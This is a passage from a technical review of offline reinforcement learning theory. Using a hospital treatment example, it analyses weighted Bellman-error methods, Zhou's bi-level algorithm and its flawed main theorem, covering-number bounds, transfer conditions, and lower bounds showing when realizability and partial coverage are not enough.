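for every function $f$. The algorithm looks for weights that come close to satisfying this equation for every $f$ in a class, and then estimates the value of $\pi$ from the weighted average of the recorded rewards. It doesn't need to know the doctors' policy. The weights don't have to be right everywhere, either. If the only test is $Q^\pi$ itself, a suitable constant weight gives the correct value. If the weights and value functions are linear in the same features, both methods reduce to LSTDQ, a standard algorithm that solves a system of linear equations.

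Someone still has to choose $\Omega$. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) compares the two approaches as projections of the Bellman error. Fitted Q-iteration and related methods project it onto the value-function class. Weight methods can project it onto a different class, which is better if that class contains the density ratio, but the paper notes that people rarely know enough to choose such a class. The hospital, for example, would have to guess how a new treatment rule changes the mix of patients in the coming weeks.

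### A cautious value for every policy

Zhou uses weighted averages to choose a policy, which requires all three classes at once. For each policy $\pi$, the algorithm keeps the value functions that pass every test on the records:

$$\mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\Big\{q\in\mathcal{Q}:\ \sup_{\tau\in\Omega}\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\tau(s_i,a_i)\big(r_i+\gamma q(s_i',\pi)-q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big|\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

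It then assigns each policy $\pi$ the smallest value of $q(s_0,\pi)$ over the functions $q$ in this confidence set, and selects the policy $\hat\pi$ with the largest assigned value. Zhou calls the method bi-level because an optimisation over value functions is nested inside one over policies.

Suppose every weighted average on the records is within $\varepsilon$ of its expectation, for all $\tau$, $q$ and $\pi$ at once, and suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $Q^\pi$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Each $Q^\pi$ has expected averages of zero, so it passes the tests, and the cautious value never exceeds the true one. Now let $\pi$ be any policy whose density ratio $w_\pi$ is in the convex hull of $\Omega$, and let $\underline q$ be the function that gives $\pi$ its cautious value. Its averages are at most $\varepsilon$ on the records and so at most $2\varepsilon$ in expectation. Therefore

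$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \text{cautious value of }\hat\pi\ \ge\ \underline q(s_0,\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The whole statistical problem is now to find how small $\varepsilon$ can be.

The number of records needed depends on the size of the weights. If no test function exceeds $U_\infty$, the terms in the average can be as large as $U_\infty V$, and Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of records proportional to $U_\infty^2V^2$. Bernstein's inequality replaces $U_\infty$ with $U_2$, the largest $L_2$ norm of a test function under $\mu$. A density ratio averages 1 under $\mu$, so its $L_2$ norm is at most $\sqrt{U_\infty}$. For a policy that visits only a group making up 1% of the records, the ratio can be 100 on that group. Its $L_2$ norm is then 10, so the number of records needed grows by a factor of 100 under Bernstein's inequality instead of 10,000 under Hoeffding's.

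To keep the norm small, Zhou adds a detection function that is zero when a weight equals 1 and grows as the weight moves away from 1. The experiments use $\frac12(x-1)^2$. The algorithm tests only with weights whose average detection value is below a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the noise but also excludes the density ratios of policies that differ greatly from the doctors' policy.

### Covering three classes at once

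Each function to control is now a product,

$$g(z)=\tau(s,a)\,\delta_{q,\pi}(z),\qquad \delta_{q,\pi}(z)=r+\gamma q(s',\pi)-q(s,a),$$

with one member from each of $\Omega$, $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\Pi$. We can replace the members one at a time. If $\bar\tau$, $\bar q$ and $\bar\pi$ are the nearest centres, and $\delta$ and $\bar\delta$ are the corresponding brackets, then

$$g-\bar g=(\tau-\bar\tau)\,\delta+\bar\tau\,(\delta-\bar\delta).$$

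The factor $\delta$ is at most $V$ in absolute value and $\bar\tau$ is at most $U_\infty$, so a small change in each class makes a small change in $g$. Every combination of three centres gives a centre for the products, and the covering numbers multiply. When Haussler's bound supplies the three factors, the exponents add up to

$$D=D_\Omega+D_Q+D_\Pi,$$

which Zhou calls the effective pseudo-dimension. The resulting bound on the size of the cover is

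$$e^3(D_\Omega+1)(D_Q+1)(D_\Pi+1)\Big(\frac{16e\,C_*^2}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{D},$$

where $C_*=V(2+\gamma U_2)+U_2(1+\gamma)+\lambda L$. Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the detection function and $\lambda$ is the weight that the algorithm gives it.

Working in $L_1$ on the recorded points gives a similar formula with fewer constants. Allow an error of $\varepsilon/3$ from each class. This requires a cover of $\Omega$ at tolerance $\varepsilon/(3V)$ and a cover of $\mathcal{Q}$ at tolerance $\varepsilon/(6U_\infty)$. It also requires policies whose action probabilities differ by at most $2\varepsilon/(3U_\infty V)$, summed over actions and averaged over the next states. With at most four actions, Haussler's bound gives

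$$N_1(\varepsilon,\mathcal{G})\le e^3(D_\Omega+1)(D_Q+1)(D_\Pi+1)\Big(\frac{12e\,U_\infty V}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{D},$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of products. With $K>4$ actions the 12 becomes $3K$.

Suppose all three classes have pseudo-dimension 10 and the tolerance is a tenth of the largest possible value, $U_\infty V$. The logarithm of the bound for a single class of dimension 10 was 43.4. For the product class it is

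$$3(1+\log 11)+30\log(120e)\approx10.2+173.6=183.8.$$

Tripling the dimension accounts for 130 of this increase, and the rest comes from splitting the tolerance. In Pollard's inequality, at the same relative accuracy and with $\delta=0.05$, the total logarithm rises from 69.2 to 251. Adding the second and third classes therefore requires 3.6 times as many records for the same accuracy, or makes the error 1.9 times larger for the same number of records. The size of the weights can easily have a larger effect.

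### Checking the cover

Zhou's derivation of the cover has four gaps. None of them changes the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, and closing them costs only constants and logarithms.

The $L_2$ norm of $\tau(\delta-\bar\delta)$ is at most $U_\infty$, the bound on the largest value of $|\tau|$, times the $L_2$ norm of $\delta-\bar\delta$. The derivation uses $U_2$ in place of $U_\infty$, which is not valid in general. For example, suppose $\tau$ is 10 on 1% of the patients and 0 on the others, so that its $L_2$ norm is 1, and two value functions differ by 1 on only those patients. The value functions are at distance 0.1, but their products with $\tau$ are at distance 1. Replacing $U_2$ with $U_\infty$ adds at most a multiple of $D\log(U_\infty/U_2)$ to the logarithm of the covering number. The factor $U_2$ in front of the square root comes from the variance and does not change.

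The derivation also assumes that $q(s',\pi)$ and $\bar q(s',\pi)$ are close whenever $q$ and $\bar q$ are close under $\mu$, which can fail. Suppose the doctors always gave the drug to patients with very low blood pressure. Two functions that differ only in the value they give to withholding it from those patients are at distance zero under $\mu$, but they can give very different targets for a policy that withholds it. For each policy centre $\bar\pi$, we therefore need to cover $\mathcal{Q}$ under an equal mixture of the recorded state-action pairs and the next states paired with actions from $\bar\pi$. Haussler's bound is the same for this mixture as for $\mu$. Since the same $q$ appears in the prediction and the target, one cover is enough and the exponent stays at $D_Q$. In fitted Q-iteration, the exponent was $2D_Q$ because the prediction and the target involve two different functions.

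Zhou covers the classes under $\mu$ instead of on the records. The fix is again to symmetrise and cover the recorded points, which multiplies the number of records by a constant.

**The tolerance.** The proof sets $\varepsilon$ to order $n^{-1/2}$, so the factor $(1/\varepsilon)^D$ contributes $\frac D2\log n$ to the logarithm of the cover. Zhou's final complexity measure leaves this out:

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta)=\big(e^D\max\{D_\Omega,D_Q,D_\Pi\}+1\big)^3\big(\max\{1,L\}\,U_2\big)^{2D}.$$

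The powers of $e$ and $U_2$ come from the constants in the cover, but the formula does not depend on $n$ or $\varepsilon$. For three classes of dimension 10, weights up to 4, $U_2=2$ and the quadratic detection function, $L$ is 3 and $\log\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta)$ is about 204. The missing term, which depends on $n$, is 138 for 10,000 records and 207 for a million, where it is about as large as $\log\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta)$.

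The cover's formula has a related error. Haussler's $L_2$ bound squares both the scale and the tolerance, but Zhou's version squares only $C_*$ and not $\varepsilon$. With both squared, the missing term would be $D\log n$. The $L_1$ cover avoids the squares and gives $\frac D2\log n$. Chaining could remove the $\log n$ from the $n^{-1/2}$ term, though the simple version given earlier would replace $U_2$ with the full range of the products. Zhou's separate theorem for linear classes does keep a $\sqrt n$ inside its logarithm.

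### The terms of the main theorem

Zhou's main theorem bounds the loss $J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, whether or not the data covers it. It compares $\pi$ with an intermediate distribution $\rho$ on state-action pairs, chosen to minimize the bound subject to $\rho/\mu$ having $L_2$ norm at most a constant $U_2^\star$. Up to constants and a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bound is the sum of four terms.

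| Term | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Sampling error for averages under $\rho$ | $U_2^\star\sqrt{\log(\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta)/\delta)/(nM)}$ |
| Bias | Where there are data, the part of $d_\pi$ that exceeds $\rho$ | That part's probability times $\sqrt{\log(\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta)/\delta)/n}$ |
| Misspecification | How far $\mathcal{Q}$ is from containing every $Q^\pi$ | About $\sqrt{\varepsilon_Q}$, where $\varepsilon_Q$ is the squared Bellman error of the best candidate |
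| Extrapolation | Where there are no data, the part of $d_\pi$ that exceeds $\rho$ | Disagreement between the highest and lowest functions in the confidence set |

$M$ measures how strongly the detection function curves, and equals 1 when that function is quadratic. Moving $\rho$ towards $d_\pi$ reduces the bias but raises $U_2^\star$, which increases the uncertainty.

The theorem is false in the generality Zhou claims for it, and two small examples show why. Zhou presents it as the first guarantee that needs only realizability of $\mathcal{Q}$, with no assumption about coverage or about whether $\Omega$ contains the right weights.

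Let $\gamma=0$, so a treatment's value is the probability that the patient is stable at the next reading. Suppose this probability is 0.9 with the drug and 0.2 without it, and doctors decide whether to give the drug by tossing a coin. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain the true function and a wrong one, which assigns 0.1 to giving the drug and 1.0 to withholding it. Let $\Omega$ contain only the constants between 0 and 2. The wrong function's errors are 0.8 and $-0.8$, which cancel on average under any constant weight, so it stays in the confidence set however many records there are. The cautious value is then 0.1 for always giving the drug and 0.2 for never giving it, so the algorithm withholds the drug and loses 0.7. All four terms in the theorem still shrink to zero as $n$ grows, because the data covers both actions equally and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the true function.

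The mistake is in a lemma that the root-mean-square Bellman error is at most $\varepsilon/C$ if all the weighted averages are at most $\varepsilon$ and the test functions have $L_2$ norm at most $C$. The proof uses equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which requires $\Omega$ to contain a multiple of the Bellman error. Here all the averages are zero while the root-mean-square error is 0.8. Requiring $\Omega$ to contain a multiple of every Bellman error would repair the lemma, but that is close to the completeness assumption the method was designed to avoid.

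The guarantee of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ proved above still holds under the weaker assumption that the convex hull of $\Omega$ contains $w_\pi$ for the policy we want to compete with. In the example, this adds the test function that is 2 for the drug and 0 otherwise. The wrong function then has an average of 0.8, so it is removed. If the hull only contains an approximation $\tau$ to $w_\pi$, the bound grows by at most $V\,\mathbb{E}_\mu|w_\pi-\tau|/(1-\gamma)$, and more data doesn't reduce this term.

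In the second example, which concerns extrapolation, the doctors never gave the drug. $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the true function and another that assigns 0.1 to giving the drug and 0.2 to withholding it. Both fit the records perfectly under every test, and the algorithm again withholds the drug and loses 0.7. But the theorem allows $\rho$ to put any amount of probability where $\mu$ is zero, because the $L_2$ norm under $\mu$ ignores those points. Choosing $\rho=d_\pi$ makes the bias and extrapolation terms vanish, so the bound again goes to zero. The proof relies on writing an average under $\rho$ as a weighted average under $\mu$, which is possible only if $\rho$ puts no probability where $\mu$ is zero. With that restriction, the extrapolation term remains for every policy that reaches state-action pairs with no data.

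### What the third class buys

The added assumption on $\Omega$ lets us compare the method with fitted Q-iteration on the hospital's problem. As before, the value functions are linear, with eight weights and values between 0 and 10. The test functions are linear in the same eight features, with values between 0 and 4 and $L_2$ norm at most 2. The policies are softmax policies with four parameters in a set of diameter 20. The effective pseudo-dimension is at most $8+8+4=20$. All three classes have covers that hold at every state, so Bernstein's inequality and the union bound apply without symmetrisation.

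For $\gamma=0.9$, a policy loss of 1 requires $\varepsilon=0.05$. Allowing 0.002 of this for the cover, the logarithm of the number of centres is about 251, and the requirement is roughly

$$n\ge\frac{2U_2^2V^2\times254}{0.048^2}\approx89\text{ million records}.$$

Fitted Q-iteration needed about 60 billion records for the same loss, even though its bound covered only one class. Most of the difference comes from the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in its bound. The two figures also rest on different assumptions: fitted Q-iteration needs a Bellman complete class, while the weighted method needs its function classes to contain the value function of every policy in $\Pi$ and the density ratio of the policy it competes with. Even so, 10,000 records are still far too few, because the bound on the loss only falls below 10 at about 750,000.

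### The practical algorithm

Searching for the best policy under these constraints is computationally hard, so Zhou also gives a version that replaces the confidence set with a penalty. For each policy it looks for the function $q$ that minimises

$$q(s_0,\pi)+\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\,W(q),$$

where $W(q)$ is the largest weighted average on the records and $c$ is a constant to choose. (The full objective also subtracts $\lambda$ times the detection function, and the algorithm alternates between updating $q$ and $\tau$.) It then raises the probability of actions to which $q$ gives a high value, and projects the result back onto a parametric policy class. The projection keeps $D_\Pi$ fixed however many updates there are, which avoids the product of covers that makes other actor-critic methods expensive. It is exact for linear value functions and softmax policies on the same features, provided the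 parameters stay within their limits. For neural networks it generally isn't, and the theorem has no term for the resulting error.

Zhou proves that the statistical error of this version is of order $n^{-1/4}$. In the proof for linear classes, the rate comes from balancing two terms that depend on $c$. Noise in the penalty can raise the estimate of the policy's value by up to $c\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. When $c$ is smaller, the minimiser can have larger Bellman errors and a lower value, which adds about $V/c$ to the bound. The sum is smallest when $c$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, or about $n^{1/4}$, and is then of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

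This treats the two errors as if they could both be at their worst. But a function with a large $W(q)$ has already paid for it in the penalty. Because $Q^\pi$ is one of the candidates, the chosen $q$ overestimates the current policy by at most $c(\varepsilon-W(q))/(1-\gamma)$. The error in the value of the policy we compete with is at most $(\varepsilon+W(q))/(1-\gamma)$, if its density ratio is in the hull of $\Omega$. The sum is

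$$\frac{(c+1)\,\varepsilon+(1-c)\,W(q)}{1-\gamma},$$

and with $c=1$ it is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same as for the confidence set. So a fixed penalty gives the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, at least if the algorithm solves the inner problem exactly and leaves out the detection function. The error from updating the policy a finite number of times comes on top of this.

Zhou checked the slower rate in a simulated environment where the best action is always $\beta s$, a fixed linear function of the state, and the reward is a negative quadratic function of the action's distance from it. The data contain the best action plus Gaussian noise, with more noise giving wider exploration. The loss fell at close to $n^{-1/4}$ at every noise level. This is weak evidence about the rate elsewhere, because it comes from one environment with a behaviour policy centred on the best action. The observed rate may also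 be partly due to tuning, because Zhou's selection rule sets $c$ proportional to $n^{1/4}$ up to a logarithm, and a penalty that grows like this is enough to slow the bound to $n^{-1/4}$.

The algorithm also did well against other offline methods, with the best score on 7 of 15 standard simulated control tasks and the best estimated improvement for five of six patients in a diabetes dataset with about 360 transitions per patient. The diabetes comparison relies on estimated value functions because nobody could try the learned insulin doses on those patients. The theory can't account for either result. Even with three classes of dimension 10, $U_2=2$ and 360 records, the $n^{-1/2}$ term in the bound on $\varepsilon$ is more than twice the largest possible value $V$, and the experiments used neural networks with hundreds of units for the test functions.

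## Does a small effective complexity guarantee learning from a fixed dataset?

It doesn't. The pseudo-dimension limits how far a fitted function can be from the truth on average over the recorded states and actions. A new policy visits other states and takes other actions, and the error there can be much larger even if the class is small.

Suppose the doctors never gave the drug. The hospital knows that a patient without it is stable at the next reading with probability 0.5. With the drug, the probability is an unknown $\theta$. The class has one function for each $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so its pseudo-dimension is 1. All of these functions agree on every recorded pair, so each has zero estimation error and covers the class under $\mu$ at every tolerance, which makes the bounds of the earlier sections as favorable as possible.

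But the records are the same whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. A learner that gives the drug with probability $p$ loses $0.5(1-p)$ if $\theta=1$ and $0.5p$ if $\theta=0$. In one of these cases it loses at least 0.25, with a hundred records or a billion. (The extrapolation term in Zhou's theorem is meant to account for this kind of error.)

If the doctors gave the drug to one patient in 100, the hospital can learn $\theta$, but slowly. An error of 0.1 in $\theta$ adds only $0.1^2/100 = 0.0001$ to the mean squared error under $\mu$. The root-mean-square error on the records can therefore be as small as 0.01 when the estimated value of always giving the drug is off by 0.1.

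### The policy transfer condition

*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* measures this growth in the error with two numbers, an exponent $\rho$ and a factor $C$. They describe the transfer from the data to a policy $\pi$ if

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[f-g]\big|^{2\rho}\le C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f-g)^2\big]$$

for all $f$ and $g$ in the class. For a single decision per patient, it is enough to let $g$ be the true function. In the example with one patient in 100, the condition holds with $\rho=1$ and $C=100$.

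Least squares has a mean squared error of order $d/n$ under $\mu$, up to a logarithmic factor. With the condition, the error in the value of $\pi$ is then of order $(Cd/n)^{1/(2\rho)}$. For $C=10$, $d=10$ and a million records, this rate is 0.01 at $\rho=1$ and 0.1 at $\rho=2$. Reaching 0.01 at $\rho=2$ takes 10 billion records.

A concentrability coefficient $\kappa$ always gives a transfer condition with $\rho=1$ and $C=\kappa$, because

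$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f-g]\big)^2\le\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(f-g)^2\big]\le\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f-g)^2\big].$$

The converse is false. Suppose a drug works only at or above some unknown dose, so each candidate $f_t$ is 1 for doses of at least $t$ and 0 for lower ones. The true cutoff is 0 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. Half of the recorded doses are spread evenly below 0. The other half are above 0, with density proportional to $a^3$ at dose $a$, so doctors almost never prescribed doses just above the cutoff. The policy spreads its doses evenly over the whole scale.

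If the hospital's estimate of the cutoff is too high by $t$, the policy's estimated value is wrong by $t/2$, but the mean squared error on the records is only $t^4/2$. For $t=0.1$ these are 0.05 and 0.00005, and 10,000 records contain on average half a dose in the relevant range. The density ratio is infinite at the cutoff, and no finite $C$ works with $\rho=1$. With $\rho=2$ the condition holds with $C=1/8$, so the hospital can still learn, at a slower rate. (Nguyen-Tang and Arora give this example with a general power. Their text puts the smallest exponent at twice the value their definition implies.)

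They also give an example in which the data and the target policy share no actions, yet transfer is perfect. The actions are points in space, each candidate function is 1 on one side of a plane through the origin, and each policy chooses uniformly from a sphere centered at the origin. This is weaker evidence for the new measure, because every policy in the example has value one half and there is nothing to learn.

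For one-step decisions, a hospital could estimate both sides of the condition from its own records, since its choice of treatment doesn't change which patients arrive. With many steps, the left side depends on the states that $\pi$ would reach, so the condition is much harder to check.

### Why no algorithm can do better

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that for one-step decisions, every algorithm loses at least a constant times $(Cd/n)^{1/(2\rho)}$ on some problem with $\rho\ge1$. The problem has $d$ equally common types of patient and two treatments. The standard treatment works with probability $\frac12$. The new one works with probability $\frac12+\frac\varepsilon2$ or $\frac12-\frac\varepsilon2$, separately for each type, so there are $2^d$ possible worlds. The function class has one function for each world and has pseudo-dimension $d$.

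The doctors give the new treatment with probability $\varepsilon^{2\rho-2}/C$. If $f$ is wrong about $m$ of the $d$ types, its mean squared error under $\mu$ is $\varepsilon^{2\rho}m/(Cd)$, and its error in the value of any policy is at most $\varepsilon m/d$. The transfer condition holds because $(m/d)^{2\rho}\le m/d$.

Each type has about $n\varepsilon^{2\rho-2}/(Cd)$ records of the new treatment, and it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records to tell whether the treatment is better or worse. There are too few when $\varepsilon^{2\rho}$ is below a constant times $Cd/n$. The proof sets $\varepsilon=(Cd/(32n))^{1/(2\rho)}$ and shows that the loss is at least $\varepsilon/16$ in some world.

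With $C=d=10$ and a million records, the two exponents give quite different hospitals:

| | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference $\varepsilon$ between the treatments | 0.0018 | 0.042 |
| Share of patients given the new treatment | 10% | 0.018% |
| Records of it for each type | 10,000 | 18 |
| Records needed, roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 320,000 | 570 |
| Proven loss, $\varepsilon/16$ | 0.00011 | 0.0026 |

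The proven losses are far below 0.01 and 0.1, so those figures only show how the loss scales. For $\rho>1$, the share of patients who get the new treatment shrinks as $n$ grows. If the doctors give it at a fixed rate, $\rho=1$ applies with a larger $C$, and the loss eventually falls like $n^{-1/2}$.

The theorem's printed condition on $n$ includes $C^{1/(\rho-1)}$, which would rule out $\rho=1$ for every $C>1$. The exponent should be negative. At $\rho=1$, the proof needs only $C\ge1$ and enough records to keep $\varepsilon$ below one half.

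### Matching upper bounds

The paper's algorithm keeps every function whose squared loss on the records is close to the smallest, gives the current policy the lowest value any of these functions assigns, and improves the policy step by step. If each of the $K$ actions has its own function from a class of pseudo-dimension $d$, the regression part of the bound is of order

$$\Big(\frac{C\,Kd\log(dn)}{n}\Big)^{1/(2\rho)}.$$

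In the running example with two actions, that is 0.057 at $\rho=1$ and 0.24 at $\rho=2$, ignoring constants. The full theorem also has a term that covers the values of all possible policies, which is vacuous because of the faulty covering lemma described earlier.

The same rate holds if the policy comes from a class $\Pi$ of finite dimension. Suppose the hospital picks the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest cautious value, and the algorithm has retained the true function $f^*$. Then, by the argument used for Zhou's method, the value of this policy is at most $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^*-f_\pi]+2\Delta_n$ below that of any $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Here $f_\pi$ is the retained function that gives $\pi$ its lowest average on the records, and $\Delta_n$ is the largest gap between recorded and expected averages of $f(\cdot,\pi)$. The transfer condition bounds $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^*-f_\pi]$, and the cover of $\mathcal{Q}$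 and $\Pi$ from the section on policies shows that $\Delta_n$ is of order $\sqrt{(D_Q+D_\Pi)\log n/n}$. When $C\ge1$, $\rho\ge1$ and $D_\Pi$ is no larger than $D_Q$, the transfer term is the larger one, up to logarithms.

The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of $K$, because the lower bound has only two actions. For 100 doses with separate functions, the upper bound on the number of records is about 100 times the lower bound, ignoring the logarithm.

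For decisions over $H$ days with rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound becomes $(H^2Cd/n)^{1/(2\rho)}$ and the upper bound becomes $H(H^2CKd/n)^{1/(2\rho)}$. The upper bound also assumes that the class contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy and is Bellman complete. Completeness makes each Bellman error a difference between two members of the class, so the transfer condition applies to it. The proof needs the same correction, which adds $D_\Pi$ to $Kd$.

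In the lower bound's construction, only the first day's treatment matters and the patient then earns the same reward every day, so errors can't build up from day to day as they can in the upper bound. For $H=10$, the upper bound's extra factor of $H$ in the loss means 100 times as many records at $\rho=1$ and 10,000 times as many at $\rho=2$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora don't claim that learning requires a finite pseudo-dimension and a transfer condition, and they leave open which conditions are necessary.

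### Linear features over many days

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that evaluating a policy can require a number of records exponential in the horizon $H$, even when the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features. The data in the proof also covers the features as evenly as possible, in that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ is $1/d$, the largest value it can have for features of length at most 1. Least squares succeeds under these assumptions when $H=1$. For longer horizons, every algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate the value of a policy to within a constant. For the hospital's eight features, that is about a million records for a ten-day stay and about $10^{18}$ for a thirty-day stay.

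A version with one action and four features shows where the exponential comes from. On each day the records contain four states, each with one feature equal to 1 and the others 0. The next state is always a special state with all four features equal to $\frac12$, and the records contain no transitions out of a special state. The true weights on day $h$ all equal some number $w_h$, so the special state has value $4\times\frac12w_h=2w_h$. The recorded states give no reward before the last day, so until then $w_h$ equals the value of the next special state, and $w_h=2w_{h+1}$.

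The value doubles with each day we go back. Suppose a patient starts in the special state of day one and stays ten days. The patient's total reward is 1 if the average reward in the recorded states on the last day is $1/1024$, and 0 if that average is 0. The rewards that make up the difference come in the special states, which the hospital has never seen, so the only evidence is the last day's average reward. Telling $1/1024$ from 0 takes about a million noisy observations.

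The class has pseudo-dimension 4, and each day's regression is accurate on the recorded states. But an error shared by the four weights doubles at the special state and then becomes part of the previous day's target. Wang and colleagues show that the standard regression method's estimate is unbiased here, with variance that grows exponentially with the horizon.

Either of two assumptions would prevent this failure, but neither holds here. Concentrability fails because the data never contains the special states. Bellman completeness fails because applying the Bellman operator to the zero function gives the immediate reward, which no linear function can match before the last day. On those earlier days, the reward is zero at the four recorded states but positive at the special one.

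### Two functions and many states

Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and concentrability alone are not enough for sample-efficient offline learning. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* using a class of two functions, which has pseudo-dimension at most 1. Their construction has two actions and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16, and the class contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$. Every algorithm still needs at least a constant times $S^{1/3}$ records, where $S$ is the number of states.

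The only real decision is the first one. Ignoring discounting, treatment 1 is worth $\frac38$. Treatment 2 leads to a random member of a hidden set of intermediate states, and from there to a good outcome worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. The other intermediate states are unreachable, but the data contains them anyway, and they lead either to the bad outcome or to a third outcome whose reward the records never show. Two families of problems fit this description:

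| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the good outcome from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward of the third outcome | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Records that end in the good, third and bad outcomes | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |

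Treatment 1 is best in family 1 and treatment 2 is best in family 2, but each outcome occurs equally often in both families. Essentially the only evidence of which family produced the data comes from intermediate states that appear more than once. Two records from the same state both end in the good outcome with probability $1/32$ in family 1 and $1/16$ in family 2. Repeats become common only at around $\sqrt S$ records, and they never occur if the readings are continuous.

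Suppose the hospital is in family 2 and tests the function from family 1, which assigns $\frac14$ to every intermediate state. Its target is $\frac12$ at reachable states and $\frac16$ at unreachable ones. The target averages $\frac14$ over the records, so the average Bellman error is zero, and uniform convergence ensures that the estimate is close to zero. The earlier sections gave two ways to detect such a function, and both need a much larger class here. A test function that picks out the reachable states would work, but the hospital doesn't know which states those are, so $\Omega$ must contain an indicator for every possible set of them. These indicators have a pseudo-dimension of at least a quarter of the number of intermediate states. Bellman completeness would also require a separate function for every possible set, because the targets differ between reachable and unreachable states.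 The effective pseudo-dimension is therefore small here only when the guarantees' assumptions fail.

The problem is hard because the data includes unreachable states, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. Without them, the share of good outcomes in a few dozen records would answer the question. Pushforward concentrability rules out over-coverage by bounding the ratio of $P(s'\mid s,a)$ to $\mu(s')$ for every transition, including those from unreachable states. Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang proved in 2021 that realizability is enough under this stronger condition. The condition fails here because no transition in the data starts from the third outcome.

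One could object that no doctor's records contain unreachable patients. Foster and colleagues also have a theorem for data that comes from actual policies, with a requirement of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\},$$

where $C$ is now the allowed concentrability coefficient. It is much weaker for moderate problems. With $\gamma=0.9$ the last term is 1,024, so the theorem never requires more than a constant times a thousand records.

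### Covering only the best policy

The concentrability coefficient in these results takes the worst case over all policies. Real datasets rarely cover every policy, so much recent work assumes partial coverage, in which the data only has to cover the policy the learner competes with. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that partial coverage isn't enough, even when the class contains $Q^*$ and is Bellman complete. The proof uses a class of four functions.

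On the first day the doctor chooses between treatments $u$ and $v$. One works with probability $\frac12$ and the other with probability $\frac12+\Delta$. The better one leads to a random state in a large group B, and the other to a random state in an equally large group A. On the last day there are three treatments, and the doctors have always given $z$. Patients from group B earn 1 with $z$. Patients from group A earn 0 with $z$, 1 with one of the other two treatments, and $-2$ with the remaining one.

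The best policy gives the better first treatment and then $z$, for a total of $\frac32+\Delta$. The doctors chose $u$ and $v$ equally often, so the data covers this policy with a coefficient of 2. But a learner that picks the wrong first treatment ends up in group A, where it can't safely try anything except $z$, and loses $1+\Delta$.

Telling $u$ from $v$ by their immediate rewards takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records. The alternative is to find out which group a treatment leads to, and since each record covers a single day, the same intermediate state has to turn up in both first-day and second-day records. That takes about $\sqrt S$ of them. To bring the loss down to $\epsilon$, every algorithm needs at least a constant times

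$$\frac1\epsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records. At $\Delta=0.01$ the second term is 10,000, and it grows without limit as $\Delta$ shrinks. Usually a tiny difference between two actions is harmless, because choosing the wrong one costs only that difference. Here it costs more than 1. Records of whole stays would solve this example, since they show which first treatment leads to which last day, but Liu and colleagues have a longer construction for that case, whose lower bound also involves $2^H$.

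Every intermediate state has $Q^*$ equal to 1, so four functions are enough for completeness. The missing assumption is that the class contains the value of every policy. Under the policy that always chooses $z$, states in group A have value 0 and states in group B have value 1, so the class would need a function for every way of dividing the states into two groups. The class's pseudo-dimension would then be at least half the number of intermediate states.

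Liu and colleagues place their result among earlier ones. In the table, "yes" means the number of records needed depends on the size of the class, the coverage coefficient and the horizon, but not on the number of states.

| The class | The data covers | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy | Every policy | No |
| Contains $Q^*$ | Every transition (pushforward) | Yes |
| Contains $Q^*$, Bellman complete | Every policy | Yes |
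| Contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy, Bellman complete | The policy to compete with | Yes |
| Contains $Q^*$, Bellman complete | The best policy | No |
| The same, and linear | The best policy | Yes |

### Conditions that make partial coverage enough

Liu and colleagues split the loss into two parts. The estimation error, $E$, is the squared average Bellman error, under the best policy, of the worst function that the records haven't ruled out. The decision complexity is the loss from having to choose one policy while several functions remain possible.

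Suppose two value functions remain for treatments $x$ and $y$. The first gives them values 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. A common cautious method picks the function whose best value is lowest. Here that is the second, so the method gives $y$ and loses 1 if the first function is true. Zhou's method scores each policy by its own lowest value across the functions, so it picks $x$ and loses at most 0.02. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues minimises the worst shortfall over the remaining possibilities, with an allowance for those whose best policies the data covers poorly.

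A gap between the best action and the next best is one way to limit the decision complexity. If the gap in $Q^*$ is at least $\Delta$ in every state, the bound on the loss is

$$\frac{H^2}{2\lambda\Delta^2}+2\lambda E$$

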